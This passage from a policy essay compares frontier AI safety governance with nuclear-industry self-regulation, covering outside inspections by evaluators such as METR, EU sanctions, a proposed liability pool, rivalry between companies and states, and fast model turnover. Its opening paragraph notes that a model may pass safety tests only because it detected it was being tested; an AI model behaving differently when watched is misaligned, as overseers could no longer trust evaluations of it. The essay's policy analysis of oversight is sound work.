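Outside measurement of AI safety is improving but still fragile. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest thing to an INPO inspection, but they depended on Anthropic's consent. AI also has no agreed measure of success comparable to the number of emergency shutdowns at a reactor, which an inspector can count. A model may pass its safety tests only because it detected that it was being tested.

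Only the EU now has substantial sanctions. The European Commission's powers resemble the nuclear regulator's more than anything in the Seoul commitments does, but the Commission has not yet used them against a frontier developer. If it does, voluntary inspections may also become more effective, as INPO's did after Peach Bottom.

Shared exposure is the weakest of the four. An accident at one AI company can lead to stricter rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators, and the 2026 breach at OpenAI prompted politicians to ask for tougher laws. But no developer has to help pay for another's accident. If five developers agreed to split equally any damage above $1 billion caused by one of them, an $11 billion accident would cost each of them $2 billion, not counting what the company responsible paid toward the first billion. Each would then have a strong reason to inspect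 the others and to object if one dropped a safeguard.

A liability pool could also make a company less careful, since its rivals would pay for most of the damage it caused. Nuclear operators limit this risk with inspections and higher premiums for less safe plants. An AI liability pool with neither safeguard might be worse than no pool at all.

### Where the comparison fails

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, or than nuclear power had in 1979. This should make cooperation easier, because five or six companies can watch one another and notice quickly when one breaks an agreement. But a single leading AI developer that refuses to cooperate can set the pace for everyone, whereas if one utility in fifty had refused to join INPO, the rest could have kept most of the benefit.

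AI companies also compete much more directly than the utilities did. In the 1980s, most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would win customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's training systems would learn a lot that could help OpenAI compete. Inspections by rivals are therefore less practical in AI, and independent evaluators would have to do more of the inspecting. They would need enough access to do this well while keeping enough secret for the companies to accept them, and METR's experience with redacted evidence shows how hard it is to do both.

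Nuclear power technology changed slowly, so INPO's inspectors could spend decades learning how the same reactors failed and passing each lesson on to the next plant. An AI evaluator may have only a few weeks with a model before a successor with new abilities replaces it. A five-year review cycle like the Paris Agreement's would be far too slow, and even the EU code's yearly assessment could miss several generations of models. Increases in capability, as well as set dates, would probably have to trigger reviews, as they triggered tests under the developers' early frameworks.

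Rivalry between states also had little effect on American reactor safety. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs lost money, but it did not fear that a Chinese reactor would take its place. AI developers and governments often do fear losing their place to Chinese competitors, and the White House accord covers only American companies. The Paris Agreement is a closer comparison because it includes rival states and no authority can force them to comply. Its record suggests that such an agreement can bring slow improvement even while important members leave. Slow improvement may be worth much less in AI, where models' abilities can change more in a year than the agreements do.
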